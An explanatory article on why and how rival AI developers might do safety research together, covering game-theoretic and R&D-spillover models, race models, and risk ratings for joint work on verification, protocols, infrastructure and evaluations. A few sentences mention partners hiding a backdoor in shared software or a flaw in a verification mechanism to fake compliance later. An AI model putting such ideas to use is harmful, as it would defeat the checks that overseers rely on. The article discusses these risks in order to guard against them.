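# Joint research between AI developers on shared safety problems

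## What joint safety research is and what was proposed

Joint safety research is work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in which two or more organisations actively pursue one research goal together. The main organisations are developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they share several unsolved problems. No developer can yet prove that a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) will always follow a stated rule. They all have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and keep criminals from misusing their products. If one developer found a good answer to any of these problems, most of its rivals could use it too.

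Much of the work nonetheless goes on separately. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each set up their own frameworks for evaluations, the structured tests that show what a model can do or how it behaves. In-house testing lets a developer find a weakness during training and change its safeguards before release. But it also means that several companies pay separately to solve much the same problem, and the case for joint research starts from this duplication.

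### Joint research and coordination

When companies or governments "work together" on AI, they may be doing either of two things. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines coordination as several parties acknowledging shared views, or agreeing on common goals that they then pursue independently and in parallel. It defines collaboration as the parties jointly pursuing a shared goal, and uses "cooperation" for both. Joint research is collaboration in this sense. The paper notes that scholars have not settled on these terms, so other writers use them differently.

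They cite the Seoul Ministerial Statement as an example of coordination. In it, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses, but they made no joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a testing exercise that the American and British government AI safety institutes ran together.

The "Paris call for AI safety and security" is a newer case of coordination. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, had signed it by November 2026, while the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, all of which each company can do without working with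 the others. Signing the declaration doesn't start any joint work, though the "collective responses" to new threats it mentions could one day require some.

A company can sign a statement without showing anyone its code, but to run an experiment with a rival it has to share staff, data or access to a model. Most of the difficulties of joint research begin with that sharing. Some activities are borderline. For example, five companies that agree to report their results on the same test are coordinating, but they are doing joint research if they design the test together.

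### The 2019 proposal

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) was an early statement of the idea that AI developers should do safety research together. All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so the proposal came from inside one of the competing companies. They worried that competition could push developers to invest less in safety than they would prefer, because each fears that a less careful rival will get to market first. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety on the understanding that the others will do the same, which companies can do while still competing.

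They suggest four ways to bring this about: correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research and engineering challenges, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding high standards of safety. Joint research is the second and takes up four paragraphs of the paper.

What those paragraphs recommend is modest. Askell and colleagues want a more thorough mapping of possible collaborations across organisations and national borders, with particular attention to problems "whose solutions might be of wide utility". A safeguard that fits only one company's product would fail that test; a method that any developer could apply would pass it. They attach conditions, too. The work must comply with competition law and must not create security problems for the companies that take part. They then offer five areas "to consider":

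- formal verification of AI systems' capabilities, together with other safety and security work of wide application (formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the property covers);
- "AI for good" projects, for example in health or sustainability;
- coordinating on the use of particular benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that let people compare one system with another;
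- creating and sharing datasets that help safety research;
- developing countermeasures against threats that affect everyone, such as the misuse of AI-generated images, sound and video online.

The list is a set of unranked suggestions, and not all of them are joint safety research. A joint health project is not safety research, and agreeing to use the same benchmark is coordination by the definitions of Bucknall and colleagues, unless the partners also build the benchmark together. The first item is the most ambitious and the least clear. A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and it is hard to see how to specify a "capability". For example, people normally test whether a model can write a working computer virus. Askell and colleagues do not say which properties they would have partners prove.

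OpenAI's summary for a wider public, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), keeps formal verification, "AI for good" and countermeasures from the longer list but omits benchmarks and datasets. It adds that joint research is a good way to combine complementary kinds of expertise.

Askell and colleagues give four reasons why joint research would make developers more likely to cooperate on safety in general, and tie each to their analysis of when a company gains by cooperating. The most obvious is that the research can produce useful technical insights, including solutions to safety problems. Once a safeguard is cheap and well understood, companies give up less by using it and gain less by leaving it out. Joint work also helps developers know what others are working on, because partners announce their investments and their researchers talk to one another. It makes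 the shared benefits of AI concrete, which is why the proposed projects include health and sustainability. It can also lead to better decisions about what to publish or release, for instance when several parties analyse the risks of a particular system together.

The technical benefit depends on the research succeeding, but two teams that spend a year on a failed proof still gain mutual knowledge, because each learns how seriously the other takes the problem. The same paper warns that trust between companies can spiral down as well as up, and a partner that withheld its results from a joint project would give the others a reason to do the same. All four reasons are arguments from incentives. Askell and colleagues give no example of a joint project that had these effects, and few joint projects would have been available to cite in 2019.

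By their account, active collaboration between institutions was then fairly limited in quantity, scale and scope, above all across borders. There was far more of what they call implicit collaboration, in which researchers publish openly and build on each other's papers without ever agreeing to do so. They name several obstacles to going further:

- Researchers and their managers compete, and so may not want to publish some results early, or at all.
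- Ideas, data and code are hard to separate from a company's product plans and internal systems.
- Safety or security concerns can make it harder for several parties to study one system. The authors point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 and at first shared with only a small number of research partners.
- Distance, language and culture get in the way.

Better travel budgets and translation would help with the last of these. The reluctance to publish and the ties to products are harder to change because they come from competition. They probably most affect the companies with the most advanced models.

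### Three things called verification

Formal verification is the first of the five areas. The word "verification" is ambiguous because people in the field use it for at least three activities.

One is a proof about a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the system gives good answers. No programmer writes its rules down. For example, a network in a car might read road signs. Given a photograph *x* of a stop sign and a small margin ε, the property to prove might be that the network still answers "stop" for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from the same pixel of *x* by more than ε. There are far too many such images to test one by one, but a proof would cover them all. It would cover only those images, so it would not apply to a photograph of the same sign in snow. Such proofs do not yet work for the systems that worry people most. Bucknall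 and colleagues judged in 2025 that formal methods for machine learning were "severely underdeveloped" and inadequate for language models or for complex autonomous agents that deal with humans.

A proof can instead cover the software and hardware around the network. For example, the developer keeps the network's "weights", the numbers that make it up, in a file that thieves would want, and an ordinary program controls who may read that file. A proof can show that no sequence of requests will make the program give the file to an unauthorized user. The network could still give dangerous answers to legitimate users, since the proof covers only access to the file. Engineers have decades of experience with proofs about software, although Bucknall and colleagues note that very large programs in everyday use are too complex for most existing methods to handle well.

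The third activity is verification, which means checking claims that a developer or a state makes about its AI work. For example, a company might declare that it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, and an outsider would want evidence from the chips or the data centre. Verification in this sense may not involve mathematical proof. It also differs from evaluation, which tries to discover something new, such as what data a model was trained on. Verification would instead confirm or refute a claim that the model was trained on a particular dataset.

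Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" broadly enough to cover all three, and they conclude that research on verification mechanisms is one of the less challenging areas for rival states to cooperate on. Much of their reasoning is based on checks of claims, where the parties can limit the examination to facts they all already know. That reasoning applies less well to proofs about a network, which they acknowledge could reveal properties of a system that its own developers had not noticed.

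### Who takes part

Developers have the models, the computing power and most of the relevant data, so joint research on the most advanced systems can hardly happen without them. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they include Microsoft, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Not all of them want to work together. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

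Universities supply methods and people whose salaries do not come from a developer. Government AI institutes test models and advise ministers. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. ETV Bharat reports that some in the industry doubt whether CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the newest systems. The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for the most advanced developers. Under the plan described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the duties and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise.

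Independent testers are organisations outside both government and the developers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the task, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, which comes close to checking a developer's claims. Goodfire's work looks more like joint research than an audit. Its researchers will analyse models at OpenAI during training, mainly for OpenAI's own research staff, though they will also publish their findings.

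Industry bodies give competing developers a regular place to meet. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited airlines as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety, and that he saw no need for a waiver from competition law. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, a company spokesperson dated the discussions to July, when Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body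 for the industry. That places the start of the talks well before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down and agree on common safety standards.

The main joint plan from these talks was the standards body. Setting standards is coordination, because each company carries out the agreed rules in its own laboratories. It would move towards joint work if the body also tested models itself, using the companies' money and staff. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reported that in October the companies were still arguing over whether the body should do the testing or leave it to third parties, and that the body had not yet opened.

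OpenAI continued to argue publicly for common rules. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September, it called for common measurements, which are close to the benchmark item in the 2019 list, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, followed it with *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI presented as a starting point for shared safety standards.

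## When it pays rival developers to do research together

Askell and colleagues expected joint research to make rival developers more willing to keep spending on safety. They reason from a game between two companies, each of which must choose without knowing what the other will do. A company either cooperates, by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level, or defects, by cutting that work to finish sooner. A useful result from joint research can change what each choice is worth, although the research is not itself one of the choices.

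### The cooperate-or-defect game

Askell and colleagues describe a company's position with one probability and four payoffs:

- *p* is the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate.
- *a* is the company's payoff if both cooperate.
- *b* is its payoff if it cooperates and the rival defects.
- *c* is its payoff if it defects and the rival cooperates.
- *d* is its payoff if both defect.

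The company does better by cooperating when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The left side is what it can expect from cooperating and the right side what it can expect from defecting.

Suppose that *a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 2. The left side is then 6*p* and the right side 6*p* + 2, so defecting is worth 2 more whatever *p* is. Even a company that is certain its rival will be careful gets 8 by cutting corners and only 6 by being careful. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 2 each, though they could have had 6 each. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has a reason not to.

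Now suppose the two companies jointly develop a quick way to catch dangerous behaviour during training. Leaving it out saves little time, so a company gains less by defecting against a careful rival, and *c* falls from 8 to 5. A company that uses the method also falls less far behind a rival that doesn't, so *b* rises from 0 to 1. The left side becomes 5*p* + 1 and the right side 3*p* + 2. Cooperating is now the better choice when *p* exceeds 0.5.

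Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation, one for each letter.

| Factor | Change in the game | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Cooperation pays once *p* passes 0.5 |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Raising *a* from 6 to 7 as well lowers the threshold to 0.33 |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | The joint result raises *b* from 0 to 1 |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | The joint result lowers *c* from 8 to 5 |
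| Shared downside | *d* falls | Lowering *d* from 2 to 1.5 as well lowers the threshold to 0.33 |

In this example, low advantage matters more than low exposure. If the joint result only raised *b* to 1, defecting would still be the better choice at every value of *p*. If it only lowered *c* to 5, cooperation would be better once *p* passed two thirds. So it is not enough for a method to protect the careful company; it also has to take away most of what the careless one stands to gain.

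Askell and colleagues link the technical results of joint research to these two factors. They link partners' knowledge of each other's work to high trust and shared downside, and they link the other expected benefits to shared upside.

Trust still matters after the payoffs have improved. If each company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will be careful, both defect, and each finds its suspicion confirmed. An experiment gives some idea of how people form such estimates. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 participants into a two-player race. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers' preregistered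 predictions failed: players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so or when they had fallen behind. This is weak evidence about companies, because the result was not one of the registered predictions and no player was running a laboratory. But it suggests that people judge a rival largely by its last move, and a joint project would let companies see each other's moves more often.

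The game is a simplification, as its authors say. Real companies can cooperate to different degrees, may neglect safety unintentionally, and may not know whether a rival has kept its word. Modeling only a single round also makes the outlook too bleak, because companies deal with each other repeatedly and can return good conduct.

### Who pays for the research

The game takes the joint safety result for granted, but somebody has to pay for it, and a company may hesitate if much of the benefit goes to its rival. Economists call the part of the benefit that reaches other firms without payment a spillover. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how much research two competing firms would do separately and together. They were writing about ordinary industrial research that makes a product cheaper to produce. Their assumptions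 are these:

- Two firms sell the same product. The price falls by *k* for every extra unit they sell between them.
- Before any research, the highest price that any buyer would pay exceeds the cost of making one unit by *M*.
- An amount *x* of research lowers the firm's own unit cost by *x* and its rival's by *βx*. The share *β* runs from 0, where nothing reaches the rival, to 1, where the rival benefits as much as the firm that did the work.
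- The research costs *γx*²/2, so each further saving costs more than the last.
- The firms settle their research first and then compete for sales. If they cooperate, they choose the research that gives the highest combined profit, but they still compete for sales afterwards.

With research *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first firm ends up selling

*q*₁ = [*M* + (2 − *β*)*x*₁ + (2*β* − 1)*x*₂] / 3*k*.

A firm's own research always raises its sales. Its rival's research lowers the firm's costs through the spillover (the 2*β*) but also makes the rival a stronger competitor (the −1). These two effects cancel when *β* is 0.5, so the firm gains from more research by its rival when *β* is higher than that and loses when it is lower.

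The rest follows from this. The first firm's profit is *k*·*q*₁² minus the cost of its research. A firm that decides alone counts only the effect of its research on its own sales, which is 2 − *β*. Partners add the effect on each other, 2*β* − 1, and the sum is 1 + *β*. If each firm raises its research until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, the amounts per firm are

separate: *x* = *M*(2 − *β*) / [4.5*kγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)]

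joint: *x* = *M*(1 + *β*) / [4.5*kγ* − (1 + *β*)²].

Multiplying each numerator by the other formula's denominator shows when the joint amount is larger. The term (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)² appears on both sides and drops out, leaving 1 + *β* > 2 − *β*, or *β* > 0.5.

Suppose a unit costs 80 to make before any research and the highest price any buyer would pay is 180, so *M* = 100. Let *k* = 1 and *γ* = 2, so 4.5*kγ* = 9. When *β* = 0.2, separate research is 180/6.84, or about 26.3, and joint research is 120/7.56, or about 15.9. When *β* = 0.8, separate research is 120/6.84, or about 17.5, and joint research is 180/5.76, or about 31.3. The same formulas give the profits.

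| Spillover *β* | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Profit per firm, separate | Profit per firm, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 1,231 | 1,323 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 1,616 | 1,736 |

In both rows the firms earn about 7 per cent more by deciding together, but research falls by 40 per cent in the upper row and rises by 78 per cent in the lower one. As d'Aspremont and Jacquemin point out, partners can always choose the amounts they would have chosen separately, so cooperating never lowers their profit. Companies' eagerness to set up a joint project is therefore no evidence that it will increase research. When little of each company's research spills over to the others, they may like the project because it lets them all do less research.

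The socially ideal amount of research is higher than the firms choose under any of these arrangements, because buyers gain from lower prices and the firms do not count that gain. Joint research comes closer to the ideal than separate research when the spillover *β* is above 0.5, while separate research comes closer when *β* is 0.4 or less. A short erratum, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990), corrected an inverted inequality that had made part of this ranking wrong in the 1988 article.

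According to the erratum, *β* tends to be higher for basic research of general use than for work on one firm's product. Partners can also raise *β* themselves, up to 1 if they share a laboratory and use everything that comes out of it. Joint work can then increase even research that would otherwise stay inside a company. In the worked case, two firms with a spillover of 0.2 do 26.3 units of research each when they work apart. If they merged their laboratories, raising *β* to 1, they would do 200/5, or 40 each. A joint project in which the partners hold back their best results would not have this effect.

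### How well AI safety fits

The spillover model suits AI safety research in one important respect, because the research mostly produces knowledge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites economists' consistent finding that spillovers are more frequent for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets. It adds that exploratory research has large upfront costs, and concludes that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research. This argument relies on a finding about other kinds of research and does not measure *β* for AI safety research. Still, *β* for a general method of testing models is probably much nearer to 0.8 than to 0.2 once the method is published.

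Open publication has done much for AI research, but it also makes free-riding easy, a problem that doesn't appear in a model with only two firms. Suppose five developers would each gain 3 from a safety method that costs 10 to develop. The method is worth 15 to them together, but none would pay for it alone. If four share the cost, each pays 2.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead, while the fifth reads the published paper and gains the full 3. Every company would prefer to be the fifth. But if two stay out, the remaining three would each pay 3.33 and lose money, so the project collapses.

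Sharing the results only with paying members would stop the free-riding, but outsiders would go on releasing models without the safeguard, and the public would bear the consequences. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a way to make every developer pay. If the law required developers to insure with a mutual, an insurer they own jointly, it would in effect force them all into a joint venture on safety research.

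Much of the benefit also goes to people who neither build AI nor buy it. Askell and colleagues compare this with a fault in a car's brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Two carmakers that plan their research together will consider each other's profits, but they have no more reason than before to consider pedestrians, unless courts or regulators make them pay for the harm. Likewise, joint research between AI developers can correct the underinvestment that comes from spillovers between them, but not the underinvestment that comes from harm to everybody else.

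Safety can also be a selling point, which gives a company reason to keep its methods to itself. If hospitals chose between chatbots by how rarely each gave dangerous advice, the developer with the lowest rate would lose customers by sharing its technique. The strength of this motive depends on what buyers can see. Askell and colleagues note that passengers cannot judge aviation software and that users of complex AI systems are in much the same position. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that companies may have some profit motive to make AI safe, when the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but argues that fierce competition can distort this incentive. It recommends joint safety research as one remedy. The case for joint research is stronger for dangers that customers can't observe than for everyday faults that they can.

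### When being first is the prize

The game and the spillover model mostly leave out speed, but a developer that expects a very large reward for finishing first has an extra reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. With two teams, *μ*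 = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It rises to 80 per cent if there are five teams, and falls to zero if there are two teams but *e* is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, along with sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. But they also find that if both teams in the example can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Joint research could add to this risk, since it tends to show partners how far the others have got. The point about trust still holds, because in the cooperate-or-defect game it helps to know how much a rival invests in safety, whereas the dangerous knowledge in the race is about its capabilities. Partners could try to share information about safety investment but not capabilities,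 though a test of an advanced model is likely to reveal both.

Secrecy looks worse in a newer model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In it, two profit-seeking firms can change their speed at any moment while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, the leader stops to let safety catch up, even without a government order. In between, either outcome can be stable. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other later, which probably explains much of the difference.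 Developers that watch each other's releases for years look more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety widens the range of conditions in which rivals will hold back and narrows the range in which they will race. A joint project that sped up safety research could therefore encourage restraint as well as produce safeguards. But even safety progress almost as fast as the fastest possible development does not rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh also treat the rate of safety progress as given, so their firms neither choose it nor pay for it.

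Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to show the gain from going slower. In this illustration, three laboratories race because each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and 4.1 per cent under the common rule. If every laboratory instead kept racing but raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall only to 53.6 per cent.

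The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so none of these figures is a forecast, but the comparison is still a useful warning. In this model, a fivefold increase in safety work has far less effect than a slower pace, and joint research mainly provides more or better safety work. To come close to the effect of a slower pace, it would need to produce a much larger improvement or make it easier to agree on a common rule.

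### The case for leaving safety to rivalry

Some economists would object that competition already gives companies a reason to work on safety, and that joint projects could weaken that reason. The upper row of the spillover table supports this objection. When *β* is 0.2, firms that plan together do 40 per cent less research, and each firm's unit cost falls by 19 instead of 32, so the reduction in research is not a saving on duplicated work.

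Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar result in a model of the AI market with a supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice costs its agency money, and the agency can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training. Tsoy finds that competing firms spend more on this than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower costs takes sales from the others. With two firms whose products are nearly identical, each firm's gain from lowering its own costs is almost twice the combined gain to both. The firms would therefore spend less on safety if they set their budgets jointly.

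Part of the reply comes from the same model. Safety training by the supplier helps every firm that uses its AI model, but the supplier's fees do not capture the whole benefit, so it may do too little, even though the firms as a group would be willing to pay for more. When the supplier does more, the firms do less themselves, but overall safety does not fall. If each firm wants a level of 100 and the supplier provides 40, the firm adds 60. If the supplier provides 120, the firm adds nothing and still gets more than it would have paid for. A joint project on basic methods is more like the supplier's training than the agencies' separate budgets, though this is an analogy, since Tsoy does not model joint projects between developers.

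What the partners decide together also matters. In the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, cooperating firms settle all of their research jointly, so they can agree to do less of it. A joint project on one shared problem need not limit each company's other research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* examines firms that do both joint and separate research, and finds that each kind makes the other more productive, because what partners learn from one another also helps their own projects. In its two-firm version, joint work makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of all research, and the share increases with the spillover.

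The objection is convincing for faults that customers notice and punish developers for. Tsoy's model covers toxic language, unqualified advice and similar errors, but not catastrophic risks. A developer cannot win customers by preventing a disaster they have never seen and could not trace to one company's neglect, so competition gives it little reason to pay for that work.

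## Which safety problems suit joint work

Rival developers have the strongest reason to share the cost of research when it concerns dangers that their customers cannot see. Many problems fit this description, and some of them would make poor joint projects. Askell and colleagues wanted partners to look for problems whose solutions have "wide utility", but did not explain how to recognise such problems.

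### A test for wide utility

Three questions help to show what the partners would gain from a project.

- Would the result work on other developers' models? A way to detect that a model is hiding an ability might work on any language model.
- Would it save duplicated effort? If five companies each pay a team to write much the same tests, a shared set could free most of those people for other work.
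- Would people trust the result more because rivals built it together? Hardly anyone cares who wrote a program that removes repeated web pages from training data. They care a good deal who built a device for checking whether a company has kept its word.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* adds that collaboration gives each laboratory a stake in the others' commitment to safety. Almost any joint project could have that effect, so it isn't a reason to choose one project over another.

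The gains have to be worth the risks, and Bucknall and colleagues describe four:

- **Advancing capabilities in general.** Safety research may make AI systems everywhere more powerful, including in dangerous ways.
- **Advancing a rival's capabilities.** One partner may gain more than the other, either from the results or from the knowledge and equipment it can reach during the project. A developer in the lead has the most to lose.
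- **Exposing other sensitive information.** To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know that infrastructure in depth. A joint study could show a rival where it is weak.
- **Giving a partner the chance to do harm.** A partner could misuse shared computers, or hide a backdoor (a concealed way in) in software that the two sides build together.

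Bucknall and colleagues considered cooperation between rival states such as the United States and China. Between two companies in the same country, the third risk is mainly about trade secrets, while the other three stay much the same. The researchers do not claim that their list is complete, and their ratings cover only the risks of cooperating in each area, not the benefits. A project with moderate risks may still be worth doing if the gains are large, and a very safe project may achieve little.

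### Four areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues applied the four risks to four areas where people had already begun to cooperate or had called for cooperation: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are methods of checking claims about AI systems and the resources behind them. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure is the hardware, software and organisation that safety researchers depend on.

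| Area | Advances capabilities in general | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
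| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are the judgements of researchers, who reasoned about each area and did not measure anything. They rate no risk above moderate.

Verification mechanisms get a low risk rating for capabilities because confirming a fact about a model does not improve the model. The partners can also limit what they examine. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other fly over their territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The other two risk ratings are a little higher. Designing a checking device for AI chips could require detailed knowledge of the chips, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems. A dishonest partner might also hide a flaw in the mechanism and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing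 such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find faults in them.

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all the partners already know, so they often involve little joint research. There are exceptions, such as joint work on cryptography for protecting model weights. Protocols also carry a political risk, since both companies and states have used international standard-setting to favour their own interests.

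Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A cluster of computers that partners buy for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Sharing the cluster offers some protection, since each partner is more likely to notice how the others use it. Software for running tests is much less sensitive. An international network of government institutes used two such programs, Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*, in a pilot exercise, although neither program came out of international cooperation. Pooling money also doesn't guarantee an efficient project, as shown by ITER, the international fusion reactor, which is nine years behind schedule.

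Some evaluations are hard to work on jointly. Testers have to get the best performance they can out of a model, or they will underestimate what it can do, and the techniques they use for this can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their systems. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon also require specialist knowledge that governments guard. Tests for false or biased answers have neither problem, and basic research on what makes a test reliable has little of either.

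Partners working on verification mechanisms and protocols can mostly rely on facts and methods that everyone already knows. For infrastructure and evaluations, they often have to share something new, such as access to computers or models, or a technique that one side had kept to itself. This is the main reason Bucknall and colleagues find verification mechanisms and protocols easier, though they add that rivals should not avoid the other two areas. Projects within each area differ widely, so the choice of project probably matters more than the choice of area.

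Considering the benefits also changes the ranking. Protocols have the lowest risks but produce the least new knowledge. Evaluations have moderate risks and do well on the first two questions about gains. Developers can run many of the same tests on different models, and they now fund much of this work separately. A test for biased answers would make a better joint project than its area's ratings suggest.

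### Areas of mutual interest

Participants at a conference in Singapore in April 2025 also tried to identify shared problems. There were more than 100 of them from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and researchers from Chinese universities. Their report, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), sets out priorities for safety research and marks some as "areas of mutual interest", meaning research results and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. It uses the example of aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards.

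The participants gave four main examples: risk thresholds (the levels of danger at which a developer has to act), some of the research on dangerous capabilities, records of serious incidents, and studies of how well developers' risk management systems work in practice.

The *Singapore Consensus* conference report and the paper by Bucknall and colleagues both identify certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent sources, because the report cites the paper on this point and at least five people, including Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, contributed to both.

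Bucknall and colleagues put dangerous capabilities in one of their harder areas for joint work, and the Singapore participants seem to disagree. Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the partners would share. In the Singapore example, a company that finds its new system could help criminals around the world may want to warn its rivals so that they can prepare. Bucknall and colleagues worry about sharing the methods that bring out such abilities, and the Singapore participants agreed that those methods could be sensitive. A developer can warn others about what a test found without explaining how it got the result.

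Developers can also contribute to a common record of incidents without running experiments together, so a shared interest in a problem doesn't necessarily make it a good subject for joint research. Terminology varies too. The *Singapore Consensus* uses "verification" to mean showing that a system meets its specification, and it classes hardware for checking compliance with agreements under control.

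A second conference in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which comes closer to joint research. This version defines areas of mutual interest as those in which developers have little to lose by collaborating. The participants include much of risk assessment in these areas, and they think better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may become critical within several months. They exclude sensitive intellectual property, which is a large exception because some of the methods developers most want to keep secret would help their rivals test models better.

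The 2026 edition indicates that more research is not the greatest need for some problems. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as comparatively mature, and identifies getting developers to standardise and adopt the tools as the main obstacle. An agreement to use the existing tools would probably do more on this problem than a new joint research project.

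A list with strong Chinese participation appeared in November 2026 in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei. They propose joint action in five areas:

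- evaluations of model safety;
- checks that developers carry out their safety commitments;
- incident reporting and joint responses;
- arrangements for governing AI agents and open models;
- help for countries and institutions that lack tools and expertise.

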